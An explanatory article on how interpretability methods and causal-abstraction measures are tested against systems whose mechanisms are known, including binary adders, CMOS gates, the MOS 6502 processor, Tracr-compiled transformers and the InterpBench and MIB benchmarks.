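# Testing interpretability methods on circuits whose workings are fully known

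## Adders, logic gates and the problem of checking an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers automatically, so the people who build a network know how it was trained but not what method it learned. Researchers record the signals that pass between the network's parts, alter some of them, and observe how the output changes. They then make claims of the form "this network computes X by way of Y". For example, they might claim that a network adds two numbers the way children learn to, column by column, carrying a one whenever a column overflows.

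These claims are hard to check because normally nobody knows the right answer independently. In arithmetic, for example, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models that do sums with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate neurons that each respond to some feature of the problem, such as a result between 4 and 6, with no part dedicated to carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives a different account of another model, Qwen3-4B, which appears to work out a column's digit sum and its incoming carry at the same time and then combine them. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small networks from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers and found that the networks represented the carry into each column as a position on a ring. When they replaced that internal state with one copied from a problem with a different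 carry, the output digit changed to fit the new carry in up to 84% of cases, for one middle column of their best network.

The three accounts concern different networks, so they may all be right. But even the ring account is uncertain. Satariyan and colleagues point out that because they paired problems with the same column sum, the state they copied could hold either the carry or the column's total with the carry added. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two, and there is no wiring diagram to check against.

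Checking an explanation is difficult even when the work is careful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, involving networks trained on group operations (rules for combining things, such as doing one shuffle of a deck after another). One team reverse-engineered the method such networks learn. A second team argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

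The scores researchers use to grade explanations also need checking. A common kind of score replaces the signals outside the parts that an explanation names and measures whether the named parts still perform the task. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that, of two equally large candidate explanations, such a score can be higher for the one that reproduces the network's behaviour less well. The replacement changes the conditions in which the named parts operate, and a candidate can score well by suiting the changed conditions.

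One way to check a score for explanations is to test it on systems that people already understand. A researcher can write down a correct explanation and a wrong one, apply the score to both, and see whether the results differ. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten simulated systems. Two are adders, circuits that add binary numbers, and they are small enough to follow by hand.

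### Bits and gates

A bit is a quantity with two possible values, 0 and 1. In binary notation, numbers are written using only bits, so the columns from right to left stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on instead of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Three is written as 11 (a two and a one) and four as 100.

A logic gate is a device that takes in one or more bits and puts out a single bit that depends only on them. Two input bits can occur in just four combinations, so a list of the output for each combination describes the gate's behaviour completely. That list is a truth table. Here are four common gates side by side:

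| a | b | AND | OR | XOR | NAND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when its inputs differ. NAND is AND with the output flipped. NOT, also called an inverter, flips its single input.

OR and XOR give the same output for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. They differ only when both inputs are 1, so someone who never tested that pair could mistake one gate for the other.

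### From the half-adder to the two-bit adder

Adding two bits gives 0, 1 or 2. Since 2 is 10 in binary, adding 1 and 1 means writing 0 and carrying 1. The written digit is 1 exactly when the inputs differ, which is XOR. The carry is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, which is AND. So an XOR gate and an AND gate can add two bits if both gates receive the same two inputs. Engineers call this circuit a half-adder.

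It is only half of what column addition needs, because it has no input for a carry arriving from the column to the right. Cafiero (2025), in *Ripple-carry Adder*, builds the full adder from two half-adders and an OR gate. One half-adder adds a and b. The other adds the carry-in to that result. If either of them produces a carry, the OR gate passes it on. In symbols:

sum = a XOR b XOR carry-in

carry-out = (a AND b) OR (carry-in AND (a XOR b))

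The two half-adders never both carry. The first carries only when a and b are both 1, and their XOR is then 0, so the second cannot carry.

A ripple-carry adder is a chain of full adders in which each one's carry-out is the next one's carry-in. It is named for the way a carry can travel along the whole chain. Cafiero builds a four-bit version, but two full adders are enough to add two numbers from 0 to 3. In binary, these numbers are a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, where a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits. The adder's internal carry, which passes from the right-hand full adder to the left-hand one, never appears in the answer.

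Now 3 + 1, or 11 + 01, with no carry coming in from outside.

- Right column: a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 1. Their XOR is 0 and their AND is 1. The carry-in is 0, so the sum digit stays 0, and the internal carry becomes 1.
- Left column: a₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, and the internal carry is 1. The XOR of a₁ and b₁ is 1 and their AND is 0. Adding the internal carry to that 1 gives sum digit 0 and a carry, so the carry-out is 1.

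The sum digits are 00 and the carry-out, worth 4, is 1. That makes 100, which is four.

### The half-adder in transistors

A gate on a chip is a small network of transistors. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (Ecker, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a transistor, for logic purposes, as a switch that a voltage turns on or off. CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, uses two types of transistor. An NFET conducts when its control voltage is high, and a PFET conducts when it is low. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0.

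A CMOS gate has NFETs between its output and ground, which can pull the output down to 0, and PFETs between its output and the power supply, which can pull it up to 1. A NAND gate has two NFETs in series and two PFETs in parallel. The series pair conducts only if both NFETs are on, so the output connects to ground only when both inputs are 1. If either input is 0, the path to ground is broken, and at least one PFET connects the output to the supply. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare checks all four input pairs and confirms that whenever one of the two networks conducts, the other does not. The four transistors therefore output 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise, which matches the truth table for NAND.

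A single CMOS gate can only implement what MIT OpenCourseWare calls inverting functions, in which a rising input can make the output fall but never rise. A rising input can make the output of AND rise, so designers build AND from a NAND gate followed by an inverter, which adds two transistors.

The half-adder that Méloux and colleagues simulate consists of four NAND gates and one inverter. The usual wiring is:

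- n1 = NAND(a, b)
- n2 = NAND(a, n1)
- n3 = NAND(b, n1)
- sum = NAND(n2, n3)
- carry = NOT n1

In standard CMOS this takes 4 × 4 + 2 = 18 transistors. It isn't obvious at a glance that it adds anything, but the full table is short:

| a | b | n1 | n2 | n3 | sum | carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
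| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The wire n2 drops to 0 only when a is 1 and b is 0, and n3 only when a is 0 and b is 1. The last NAND gate outputs 1 if either wire is 0, which happens exactly when a and b differ. The circuit contains no XOR or AND gates, yet "the sum is XOR and the carry is AND" is a good account of what it does.

### Two descriptions and a way to compare them

The half-adder now has two descriptions. The detailed one, called the low-level model, lists the transistors and the voltage at every point between them. The simpler one, called the high-level model, is a proposed explanation with four bits (a, b, sum and carry) and two rules.

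Neither the high-level nor the low-level model of a circuit is the "real" one. Ecker and colleagues note that engineers keep many models of the same NAND gate, including a transistor diagram, a truth table, a delay model, a power model and a physical layout, because they use each to answer a different question. A truth table, for example, is no use for estimating power consumption. The terms "high-level" and "low-level" are also relative. A network of gates is a high-level model relative to the transistors and a low-level model relative to the arithmetic.

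For the two-bit adder, Méloux and colleagues use a low-level model that simulates individual wires, each at 0 or 1. (The adder built above from two full adders has fifteen wires, counting the inputs.) The high-level model has six variables: two numbers from 0 to 3, a carry-in, the internal carry, a sum from 0 to 3 and a carry-out.

Giving the two models the same inputs and comparing their answers cannot confirm that the circuit adds in the way the explanation describes. Two numbers and a carry-in give only 32 cases, so one can test them all, but perfect agreement would show only that both models add correctly.

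That requires an intervention, which means forcing a variable to a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream. In the 3 + 1 example, the internal carry is 1. If we hold that wire at 0, the right digit is still 0, because the wire comes after the right-hand column. The left-hand adder now receives 1, 0 and 0, so it gives sum digit 1 and no carry, and the circuit's answer is 010, or two. In the high-level model, setting the internal carry to 0 removes a carry worth 2 from the total of 4, which also gives two. Both answers are wrong as arithmetic, but their agreement is evidence about the mechanism.

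This result is evidence because a different mechanism would have given a different wrong answer. Carry-lookahead adders save time by calculating later carries directly from the input bits, without using earlier carries. If the two-bit circuit worked this way, its carry-out would bypass the internal carry, but it would still match the ripple-carry adder on all 32 ordinary inputs. With the internal carry held at 0 during 3 + 1, though, its left digit would become 1 while its carry-out, computed separately, stayed at 1, giving 110, or six. A high-level model in which the carry-out depends on the internal carry is right about the ripple-carry circuit but wrong about the lookahead circuit, and testing ordinary additions would not reveal the error.

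Satariyan and colleagues made the same type of intervention when they overwrote the carry state in a multiplication network. The adder has the advantage that anyone can work out beforehand what should happen. Roughly, a high-level model is valid if it correctly predicts the result of every such intervention as well as every ordinary run.

### Ten systems with known explanations

The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues applies this idea well beyond circuits, to ten systems ranging from a gas to a processor. For each system, they wrote a low-level simulation, a high-level model that specialists would accept as correct, and a rule matching parts of the simulation to variables in the model. They also made broken versions of each by altering the explanation, the matching rule or the system itself. One broken version of the half-adder has OR where XOR should be. For the gas, they raised the density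 until the ideal gas law no longer held, and for the processor, they held one bit of a register at 0.

| System | Low-level model | High-level model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas | 128 particles attracting and repelling one another | a law relating pressure, volume and temperature |
| Predators and prey | individual animals | equations for the two population sizes |
| Heat in one dimension | randomly drifting particles | the heat equation |
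| Heat in two dimensions | a lattice of masses and springs | the heat equation |
| Magnet (Ising model) | a simulation of atoms and their spins | spins on a rigid grid |
| Compiled transformer | the internal states of a neural network | a short program that ranks numbers by size |
| Gene network | gene activity in six neighbouring cells | one on-off rule linking two genes |
| Two-bit adder | wires | numbers and carries |
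| Half-adder | transistor voltages | XOR and AND |
| MOS 6502 processor | transistors acting as switches | logic gates, or the processor's instructions |

The transformer is the only neural network in the set. Its mechanism is known because a compiler called Tracr translated the ranking program into its weights, without any training.

According to Méloux and colleagues, any measure of whether an explanation is valid should give correct explanations an error close to zero and detect broken ones. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a measure that always returned zero would meet the first and one that always returned a large error would meet the second. They tested more than thirty measures, and only some of those based on interventions did well on both.

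## What it means to know a mechanism, and why to test on known ones

A benchmark of known systems depends on what "known" means. People use "ground truth" for at least three kinds of knowledge about a system, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

Knowing a mechanism can mean knowing its complete wiring, which is a list of every part and connection. For the two-bit adder, this list covers the fifteen wires and the gates between them. It can also mean knowing the input-output behaviour, which for the adder is a table of 32 additions, or knowing the agreed higher-level account, in which the right-hand column adds its digits and passes a carry to the left. Someone could have both the wire list and the table without knowing that one of the fifteen wires is a carry, because neither labels it.

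Researchers normally have the full wiring of a trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are stored in a file. Anyone with the file can run the network on any input, record every internal signal and overwrite any of them. When researchers say they lack the ground truth, they mean a higher-level account of how the network works.

Méloux and colleagues call the accounts in their benchmark "consensual", meaning that specialists accept each one and can justify it at a stated level of description. For example, the 6502 processor has one correct account in terms of logic gates and another in terms of program instructions. They argue that natural systems rarely have such an account. Human judgments of explanations can't replace it, because users often prefer a convincing explanation to an accurate one. Scoring explanations for sparsity or stability isn't enough either,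 because a method can do well on such properties and still get the causal structure wrong.

In a test of an interpretability method, the ground truth is an account of the mechanism that someone established independently of that method. They may have designed the system, compiled it from a program, or reverse-engineered it completely.

### A processor studied as if it were a brain

The difference between knowing how a circuit is wired and being able to explain how it works is easy to overlook in a circuit of fifteen wires, because a reader who knows about carrying spots the carry at once. The difference is obvious in the MOS 6502, the processor that ran the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 chemically removed the epoxy from the Atari version, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how every transistor is connected.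 Their diagram of 3,510 transistors is accurate enough for a simulator to run the original games. Because engineers designed the chip, there is also a higher-level explanation of how it works.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip as if it were a brain. They asked whether the results led towards the explanation of how it works that engineering students learn. They based their approach on a 2002 essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio.

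They said beforehand what a satisfying answer would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes its internal state or acts on the outside world. An instruction to add two numbers switches on the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the contents of two registers (small stores of one byte each). That unit contains a byte-wide adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. So adders like the ones described above are part of what the methods should have found.

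Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated only the start-up of each game, because the simulator was too slow for real play and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls. The simulation still produced plenty of data, about 1.5 gigabytes for each second, including the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor.

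Neuroscientists learn about brain regions partly by seeing what an animal can no longer do after damage to them. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing a transistor made no difference to any game in 1,565 cases, stopped all three in 1,560, and stopped only some in the remaining 385. A neuroscientist would find these 385 the most interesting, and might mistakenly call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" if removing it stopped only that game.

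Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as those of a full adder, and have no special connection with any game. A researcher could make the same mistake with the two-bit adder by cutting the internal carry so that it stays at 0, then trying 1 + 2, 2 + 2 and 3 + 1. The first two sums still come out right because their right-hand columns produce no carry, but 3 + 1 comes out as 2. The wire now looks like a "3 + 1 wire", though the adder needs it for 16 of its 32 possible inputs. Similarly, the 1,565 harmless removals show that starting these three games does not depend on any single one of those transistors, not that the transistors do nothing.

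Jonas and Kording intervened on the chip by removing transistors, but the only result they recorded was whether the game started. This limits what the removals can show, because almost any account of the chip is compatible with a game that fails to start. Cutting the adder's carry is more informative because rival accounts predict different wrong answers. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that the removals might have meant more if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

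Jonas and Kording also tried methods that only observe the chip. Neuroscientists often plot how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of what an animal sees, and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning. They show five of these, and know from the chip's design that none of the five is directly connected to the pixel's brightness. The likely cause is that what the screen shows and what the processor is doing both change from one stage of a game to another.

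Granger causality gave more mixed results. This method predicts a signal's future from its own past, then adds the past of a second signal. If the prediction improves, the second signal is said to "Granger-cause" the first. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in five regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner averages over many neurons, and tested for these relations between them. The method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that collects results) and that the instruction decoders affect the status bits. But it wrongly indicated communication during Donkey Kong between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall.

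An answer key is most useful when a result is partly right, as this one is. The same calculation produces all the arrows, so without the chip's design nobody could tell which ones are correct.

Another analysis reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders to six underlying signals, then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose is known. Some of the six tracked the processor's two-phase clock, and one tracked the switch between reading and writing memory, but these matches explain little about how the chip processes information. Méloux and colleagues summarise the whole study as a failure to recover meaningful high-level properties. This is slightly too harsh, because the methods did recover a few true facts, though not an overall explanation of how the chip works.

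Even the wiring diagram did not help much. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, Jonas and Kording (2015) describe an algorithm that sorts the cells of a nervous system into types by their position and connections. They ran it on the part of the 6502 that holds three registers. One resulting group contained the transistors that retain data from one clock tick to the next, two consisted mostly of inverters, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. In that paper they present the result as automatic discovery of the processor's structure, but in the microprocessor study they write that it gets nowhere near an understanding of how the chip works. Both descriptions are defensible, because the grouping was real but they needed the original schematics to say what each group was for.

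Jonas and Kording are more hopeful about finding an adder in particular, which they write might be possible given a good grasp of binary encoding and a way to control the inputs and outputs of one region of the chip. The half-adder and two-bit adder benchmarks meet both conditions from the start. The benchmark task is also easier because the measures that Méloux and colleagues compare begin with a proposed explanation to accept or reject, whereas Jonas and Kording were testing methods for discovering one. They remark that testing the right structure would be reasonably easy if it were already in hand as a hypothesis.

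### Compiling a mechanism into a network

A processor is very different from a neural network, so researchers who test interpretability methods want networks whose mechanisms they already know. The two main ways to get one are to compile a program into weights and to train a network to follow a circuit chosen in advance.

Both routes produce transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols. At each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which serves as working memory. The network alternates between two kinds of layer that read from this memory and write to it. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process each position separately.

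*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler that produced the transformer among the ten benchmark systems. The compiler takes as input a program in a small language called RASP. The paper's main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first of the program's three lines marks each token as x or not x, the second selects every position up to the current one, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions.

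The compiler turns operations on single tokens into MLP layers, and operations that gather information from several positions into attention layers. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable in the program throughout the network. In this example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions at each position. Twelve encode the input, one marks whether the token is x, and one holds the fraction. Researchers therefore know what each dimension represents.

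Trained networks are not this tidy, so Lindner and colleagues also tried compressing compiled networks into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that translates between the full residual stream and a smaller one. The fraction program worked about as well with six numbers per position as with 14. A compressed sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The original had stored each token's target position as a row of numbers with a 1 in one place and 0s elsewhere, and the compressed version seems to have stored it as a single number.

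The compressed network still sorted, but no longer by the known mechanism, even though the training penalised differences from the original at every layer. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed network. Making a compiled network more realistic can therefore mean that we no longer know exactly how it works, which was the reason for compiling it.

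### Training a network to follow a circuit

Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) worried that researchers could not sensibly adjust a method on networks so unlike ordinary trained ones. For *INTERPBENCH*, they therefore wanted networks that resemble trained ones but still have a known mechanism.

Their technique builds on the interchange intervention, the kind of swap Satariyan and colleagues made when they copied a carry state from one multiplication into another. The run that supplies the state uses the source input, and the run that receives it uses the base input. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the high-level model too. If the copied state plays the role that the high-level model gives it, the two models' outputs should agree. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the percentage of swaps for which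 the outputs agree. An earlier technique, Interchange Intervention Training, adjusts the weights until swaps have the effects they would have in the chosen circuit.

But that technique only swaps the parts of the network that correspond to something in the circuit, so the remaining parts, the unmapped variables, can still help compute the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that networks they trained to 100% IIA still had parts outside the circuit that affected the answer. Their own version, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, also swaps states in the unmapped parts and penalises the network if its output then departs from the correct answer for the base input.

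InterpBench is a collection of 86 networks whose circuits are known. Tracr programs specify 85 of the circuits, and the other is a simplified version of one that other researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until both interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the percentage of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged reached 100% on validation data.

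This is a weaker kind of knowledge than a compiler provides. A Tracr network implements its program by construction, whereas the claim that an InterpBench network implements its circuit rests on tests from the same family as the methods the benchmark is supposed to judge. When Gupta and colleagues replaced internal states with average values instead of swapped ones, only parts inside the circuit mattered, as they should. When they used zeros, parts outside the circuit mattered too. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The result with zeros also has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that strict training allows an unmapped part to add a constant to the calculation, and setting that part to zero removes the constant.

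Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC intervenes on connections and discards those that make little difference, while Subnetwork Probing learns which parts it can mask without harming performance. Earlier researchers had tested both against circuits that people had found by hand, and saw no significant difference. On 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size means that a randomly chosen ACDC result would beat a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing result roughly 74% of the time. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a third method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's effect from the network's gradients (how sensitively the output responds to small changes).

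In 2026, Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks for a test that would be difficult without known circuits. They replaced some parts of each known circuit with parts from outside it, then compared the original circuits with the damaged ones, which were the same size. In one network, a score based on setting everything outside the circuit to zero ranked the damaged circuit above the original in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the damaged circuit matched the full network's answers 61.29 percentage points less often, on average, than the original did. When they used signals from other inputs instead of zeros, the error rate fell to 1.1%. Tests with zeroing also raised doubts about InterpBench's own circuits, so some of the 71.7% may result from how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks.

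Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the networks to test whether AI agents can explain a circuit that has already been located. They traced 163 components back to lines of the original programs and labelled each with its role, such as marking a token or averaging over positions. The agents examined each component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening. Results varied with the language model behind the agent. At best, agents chose the correct role from five labels for 79% of components and correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits. They did less well at describing components in detail, where the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1.

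Khan and colleagues used these networks partly to stop the agents from cheating. An agent studying a famous circuit in a public language model can recall the published explanation without doing any experiments. They also tried a circuit for adding three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8B, where the best agent explained eight of ten components correctly. Nobody designed that circuit, so the agent's explanations were judged against an earlier research team's analysis rather than a known design.

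### Looking for a carry where nobody put one

That problem is most acute in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). In one of its tasks, a method must locate a "carry the one" variable inside language models that do two-digit addition.

The high-level model splits each number into tens and ones, and has a carry variable that depends only on the ones. Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base carries a one and the source does not, so putting the source's carry into the base should give 32 instead of 42. A method has to identify which features of the network's internal state hold the carry. The benchmark then copies those features from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network answers 32. The method's score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over many such pairs, counting only problems that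 the network normally gets right.

This task uses a hypothesis in place of ground truth. Mueller and colleagues wrote the carry model because it is a sensible way to add, and high IIA would be evidence that the network adds that way. The best result for Gemma-2, with two billion parameters, was 46%, and they describe its results as at chance. The best for Llama-3.1, with eight billion, was 66%, which they call faint signs of success.

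A low score could mean that the methods failed to find the carry, or equally that there is no carry to find, a possibility that Mueller and colleagues raise themselves. They also suggest that the network may hold the carry in a form that these methods cannot pick out. The best method on Llama-3.1's additions was distributed alignment search, which is trained to find the directions in a network's state that make such swaps work. On multiple-choice questions, it found a variable for the position of the right answer with an IIA of 93% to 96% in three different models. So it can work on networks that nobody built to suit it, which makes it a little more likely that the carry is missing but does not prove it. If the network were known to be a ripple-carry adder, the 46% score would show that the method had failed.

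MIB includes one network with a known circuit, which Mueller and colleagues trained in the manner of InterpBench. For that network they could measure how well a method ranks true connections above false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing should give. The best method scored 0.81. Surprisingly, the method that measures each connection's effect exactly, by intervening on it, scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing. Most of the other methods only estimate the effect. On GPT-2, where the true circuit is unknown, the exact method had the best result on a similar task, judged by how closely its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one by one may not predict the effect of removing several together.

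### From known circuits to unknown ones

Testing a method on a known system is useful because a sound method should succeed there, so failure counts against it. If the method does succeed, that is some evidence that it will also work where the answer is unknown.

Suppose, for illustration, that a method has an even chance of being sound, and that sound methods pass a test on an adder 95% of the time while unsound ones pass 60% of the time, because adders are easy. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the chance that the method is sound from 50% to about 61%, and a failure lowers it to about 11%. The easier the known system, the weaker the evidence a pass provides. The usual objections to the argument can be read as objections to one of these two pass rates.

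We can expect a sound method to succeed on a known system only if it is meant for that kind of system, and a good method for networks might be useless on chips. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are tools for separating features when a network packs many of them into few dimensions. Gupta and colleagues did not test them on InterpBench because its networks have so few features that the results would mean little. Lindner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that some methods may rely on properties of real networks that compiled ones lack. In the numerical example, such a mismatch would lower the sound method's pass rate. If that rate fell to 60%, the same as for an unsound method, the test could not help distinguish the two.

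Jonas and Kording address this objection in the form "the brain is not a processor" and accept much of it. Neurons are analogue and slow, they work in parallel on a huge scale, and each has far more inputs than a transistor. Evolution is also very different from a small design team. They say that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they reject using these differences to excuse the methods' failures on the processor. The brain also has many modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, rhythms that may act as clock signals, and a few connections that may matter more than the bulk of its activity. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains.

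This reply works best for general-purpose statistics. Granger causality assumes nothing about neurons, so a defender can't easily say that transistors are outside its scope. The reply is less convincing for tuning curves. Jonas and Kording admit that these are arguably better suited to brains, where areas may be more strongly modular, though they add that this modularity may be an illusion. They answer the objection to turning transistor states into "spikes" by saying that the spike is already an approximation in neuroscience.

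A method's failure may also be due to a flaw in the experiment. An engineer with only recordings of three games starting up might not work out the 6502 either. A method can fail on a known network for reasons that would not arise in an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every swap came out right. That could explain why Subnetwork Probing and the plain form of edge attribution patching, which both depend on gradients, did badly. If so, ACDC did better partly because of how they built the known circuits into the networks.

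This weakens the claim, in Gupta and colleagues' conclusion, that InterpBench is a worst-case analysis. They mean that a method that can't find the right circuit there will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. But a method that depends on gradients might fail on InterpBench and still do better on a network with normal gradients. Failure on a known system still counts against a method, but researchers should ask what specifically went wrong before discarding it. On a two-bit adder, they can usually find out, because they can follow every wire.

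The objection about engineered circuits is strongest when a method succeeds on them. Designers build chips from separate modules, with few connections between them and almost no noise. Tracr networks go further and give each variable its own dimensions. A method that looks at one dimension at a time could therefore do very well on them but fail on a trained network that spreads each variable over many dimensions. Lindner and colleagues propose rotating the compiled network's internal coordinates, which would hide the variables from such a method without changing the computation. They also say researchers should treat tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

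Jonas and Kording use the same facts to support their argument. The 6502 has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip is also small and deterministic, and the simulation lets an experimenter change anything. These properties should make it easier to understand than a brain, so there is little reason to trust a method on a brain if it fails on the chip. This is a good argument about failures, which make up most of their results. But because the chip is easier, success on it is weaker evidence that a method would work on a brain.

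Tuning a method on the test circuits makes a pass even weaker evidence that the method is sound. Researchers who develop a method while watching its score on a fixed set of circuits may end up with one that works on little else. In the numerical example, if tuning let unsound methods pass 90% of the time, a pass would raise the chance of soundness only from 50% to 51%. Jonas and Kording mention the danger of overfitting, but reply that neuroscience has often borrowed tools from distant fields, such as linear systems theory, so a tool developed on processors could still be useful elsewhere. This shows that tools sometimes transfer between fields, but not how often.

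The danger applies to Méloux and colleagues too, since they built the benchmark and designed the measure that does best on it. They acknowledge that others could dispute their choice of systems, correct and broken explanations, and interventions. Their main protection is the variety of systems, because a measure tuned to adders would have no special advantage on a gas or a population of predators. They suggest that future versions include systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations, which would be a stronger safeguard.

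Their measures have an advantage in scope, however. A method for discovering circuits relies on a guess about what circuits look like, and chips and networks may differ in that respect. A measure of whether a given explanation is valid requires fewer assumptions, because it only compares what two models do when somebody intervenes. That comparison works the same way whether the low-level model consists of wires or neurons. If such a measure rates a wrong account of a half-adder as valid, its defenders can hardly reply that it was only meant for neural networks.

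## When a high-level description of a circuit is valid

Comparing the two models of the adder requires a rule for translating between voltages on wires and numbers from 0 to 3. This rule, the abstraction map, has two parts. The first assigns a group of wires to each high-level variable. The second, the value map, converts the state of each group into a value of its variable.

Méloux and colleagues group the wires of the two-bit adder like this:

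| High-level variable | Wires | Possible values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | a₁ and a₀ | 0 to 3 |
| B | b₁ and b₀ | 0 to 3 |
| Carry-in | the carry-in wire | 0 or 1 |
| Internal carry | the wire between the two full adders | 0 or 1 |
| Sum | the two sum wires | 0 to 3 |
| Carry-out | the carry-out wire | 0 or 1 |

These groups include nine of the fifteen wires. The other six run between gates inside the full adders. Méloux and colleagues treat them as internal variables, which help carry out a high-level rule but have no counterpart of their own in the high-level description.

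The value map assigns 0 to a wire between −0.1 and 0.1, and 1 to a wire between 0.9 and 1.1. It treats a pair of wires as a two-digit binary number. For example, if a₁ is at 1.02 and a₀ is at 0.03, A is 2. No wire can belong to two variables, and every value of every variable must correspond to at least one state of the wires.

The map can discard only detail that makes no difference to the rest of the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn in *Abstracting Causal Models* against replacing several variables with their total when settings with the same total lead to different outcomes. Suppose someone defined A as the number of its wires that are at 1. The settings 01 and 10 would then both give A the value 1, but adding 0 to them gives 1 and 2, so no rule could calculate Sum correctly from this version of A in both cases.

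Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that any map of this kind amounts to three simpler operations in a row. Applied to the adder, they work as follows:

- Drop the six internal wires, so that the internal carry depends directly on a₀, b₀ and the carry-in.
- Merge wires into groups, so that a₁ and a₀ become one variable whose value is a pair of voltages.
- Merge values, so that every pair of voltages close to (1, 0) becomes the number 2.

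### Two routes to the same result

A high-level model is a valid abstraction, under a given map, if it makes no difference whether a researcher intervenes and then translates or translates and then intervenes. In symbols:

τ(L(j)) = H(i)

Here i is an intervention on the high-level model and j is a matching intervention on the low-level model. H(i) and L(j) are the values of all the variables in each model after its intervention, and τ is the abstraction map. The equation, called the consistency condition, has to hold for every i and every j that matches it.

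Testing it on the adder requires the high-level rules in full:

- Internal carry is 1 if the ones digits of A and B, plus Carry-in, total 2 or more. Otherwise it is 0.
- Sum has a ones digit and a twos digit. The ones digit is 1 if the ones digits of A and B, plus Carry-in, total an odd number. The twos digit is 1 if the twos digits of A and B, plus Internal carry, total an odd number.
- Carry-out is 1 if the twos digits of A and B, plus Internal carry, total 2 or more.

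Now take 1 + 0 with no carry coming in, and force the internal carry to 1.

In the circuit, the inputs are 01 and 00. The right-hand full adder receives 1, 0 and 0, so it outputs a sum digit of 1 and would normally output a carry of 0. The intervention holds the carry wire between the two adders at 1 instead. The left-hand full adder therefore receives 0, 0 and 1, and outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0. The sum wires are at 11 and the carry-out wire is at 0, which the map translates as Sum = 3 and Carry-out = 0.

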